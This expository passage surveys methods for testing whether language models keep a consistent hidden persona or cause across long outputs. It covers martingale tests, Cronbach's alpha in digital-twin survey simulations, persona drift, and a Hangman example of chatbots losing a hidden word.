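Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 a series of 50 random zeros and ones and had them continue it. Most models passed the martingale tests over the next 25 items, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more drifted over the next 100. The researchers concluded that the models were not doing Bayesian inference about a hidden cause. They illustrated the danger with a drug company that has results for 50 patients and asks a model to generate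 another 50. If the predictions drift, the invented patients change the estimate of how well the drug works.

Later work has softened this conclusion. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models break the exact rules but measure how much this worsens their predictions. With 256 items in the prompt, two Qwen2.5 models lost between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction compared with an ideal Bayesian, whereas redrawing the driver at each of ten junctions loses about 0.43 bits per junction. But those items came from the true source, so the result is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it continues from its own output for a long time.

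In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on their own output. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift mostly disappeared if the prompt already contained five answers from separate calls to the model. Further training also reduced the drift.

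But stable probabilities don't show that the model is holding one person. A person asked the same question ten times will usually give the same answer each time, while a model with stable probabilities might keep alternating between two answers. The blind redraw passes every test in this group, because its probability of going is always 0.5, so order makes no difference and the probability doesn't drift. Falck and colleagues note that independent draws are a special case of exchangeable ones.

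To see the hidden cause, a tester has to examine whole episodes. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) sample many long continuations from a model and record how often each outcome occurs in each one. A histogram of these frequencies shows which hidden causes the model treats as possible. For long drives, it would have peaks at 0.9 and 0.1 if the car keeps its driver, and a single peak at 0.5 if it gets a new one at each step. They tried the method on a small network trained on sequences of zeros and ones. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the histogram closely matched the mathematically correct distribution.

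These methods suit repeated, interchangeable situations. Order matters in most conversations, since a question may depend on the previous answer. But a tester can still ask a persona whether she is vegetarian at the start of some conversations and after ten unrelated turns in others. The share of yeses should be about the same in both groups. Like the other martingale tests, this detects drift but not redrawing.

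### Simulated survey respondents

The most demanding check compares a system with particular people over time. Researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, and some build "digital twins", each of which uses data about one real person to answer as that person would. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that matching a population's overall answers doesn't show that a simulation preserves individual answers or the relationships within subgroups. It tests personas on answers that the same people gave but the model hadn't seen.

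Psychologists measure how well a person's answers to related questions hang together with Cronbach's alpha. For k questions,

α = k/(k − 1) × [1 − (sum of the variances of the separate answers) / (variance of the total)].

This is another form of the check on episode totals. If each junction is treated as a question, α is 0.95 when the car keeps the same driver for the whole episode and 0 when it draws a new one at every junction.

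*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their digital twins. On questions about quantitative thinking, alpha was 0.788 for the people and 0.776 for the twins. On questions about intuitive thinking, it was 0.753 for the people and 0.866 for the twins. So the twins showed no sign of changing person from one question to the next, but on the second set they were more consistent than the people. They also differed less from one another than the people did. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which simulated respondents vary too little and their answers to different questions correlate too strongly. Such a respondent may be one person throughout but a caricature, and it would score very well on a test that only set a minimum for consistency.

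Real people also contradict themselves when they answer the same questions twice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a measure that accounts for this by dividing a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency after two weeks. If a woman gives the same answer 80% of the time and her twin matches her 68% of the time, the twin scores 0.85. The measure still scores each question separately, so it can't show whether the twin's mistakes fit together as one plausible person's would. A tester could also run the same twin twice and compare how often it repeats its answers with the woman's 80%. A much lower rate would suggest that the data fit several different people.

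How the researchers ran the survey also affects the result. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) explains that one call to the model may contain many questions, which lets the model fit each answer to the ones before it. Running the survey both this way and with a separate call for each question shows whether the answers are consistent because of the respondent's description or only because the model can see its earlier answers.

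### Never fixed, or fixed and then lost

When a system fails these tests, the tester needs to know whether it never settled on one person or settled on one and later stopped imitating them. Episode totals may not distinguish these two failures, but comparing the correlation between actions close together in an episode with the correlation between actions further apart usually does.

| What the car does over ten junctions | Variance of the number of "go"s | Correlation between neighbouring junctions | Correlation between first and last |
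|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one driver | 16.9 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Redraws the driver every time | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Infers the driver from its last action only | 8.9 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Changes driver once, after the fifth junction | 8.9 | 0.64, but 0 between the fifth and sixth | 0 |

If a system's neighbouring actions are unrelated where a person's would be related, the system probably never settled on one person. A longer memory may not help, because its past actions may contain nothing that it uses. The designer has to supply a label, a fuller description or a private note. If neighbouring actions agree but distant ones don't, the system is losing the person as the episode goes on, as chatbots do when their persona drifts. The tester can put the missing early text back into the context. If consistency returns, the system had lost that information; otherwise, it may be failing to use information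 it already has.

Hidden choices can fail in both ways too. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with commercial chatbots. Gemini 3's reasoning summary showed it choosing GALAXY. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini said no, and its reasoning referred to JUNGLE instead. The player saw only six blanks and an answer consistent with them. Gemini had lost its original word because chat applications normally discard the model's reasoning between turns. GPT-5.1 also said there was no A, but it had produced no reasoning in which to choose a word, so it apparently never had one. A private note helps in both cases because the model has to write down a word and can read it again on the next turn.
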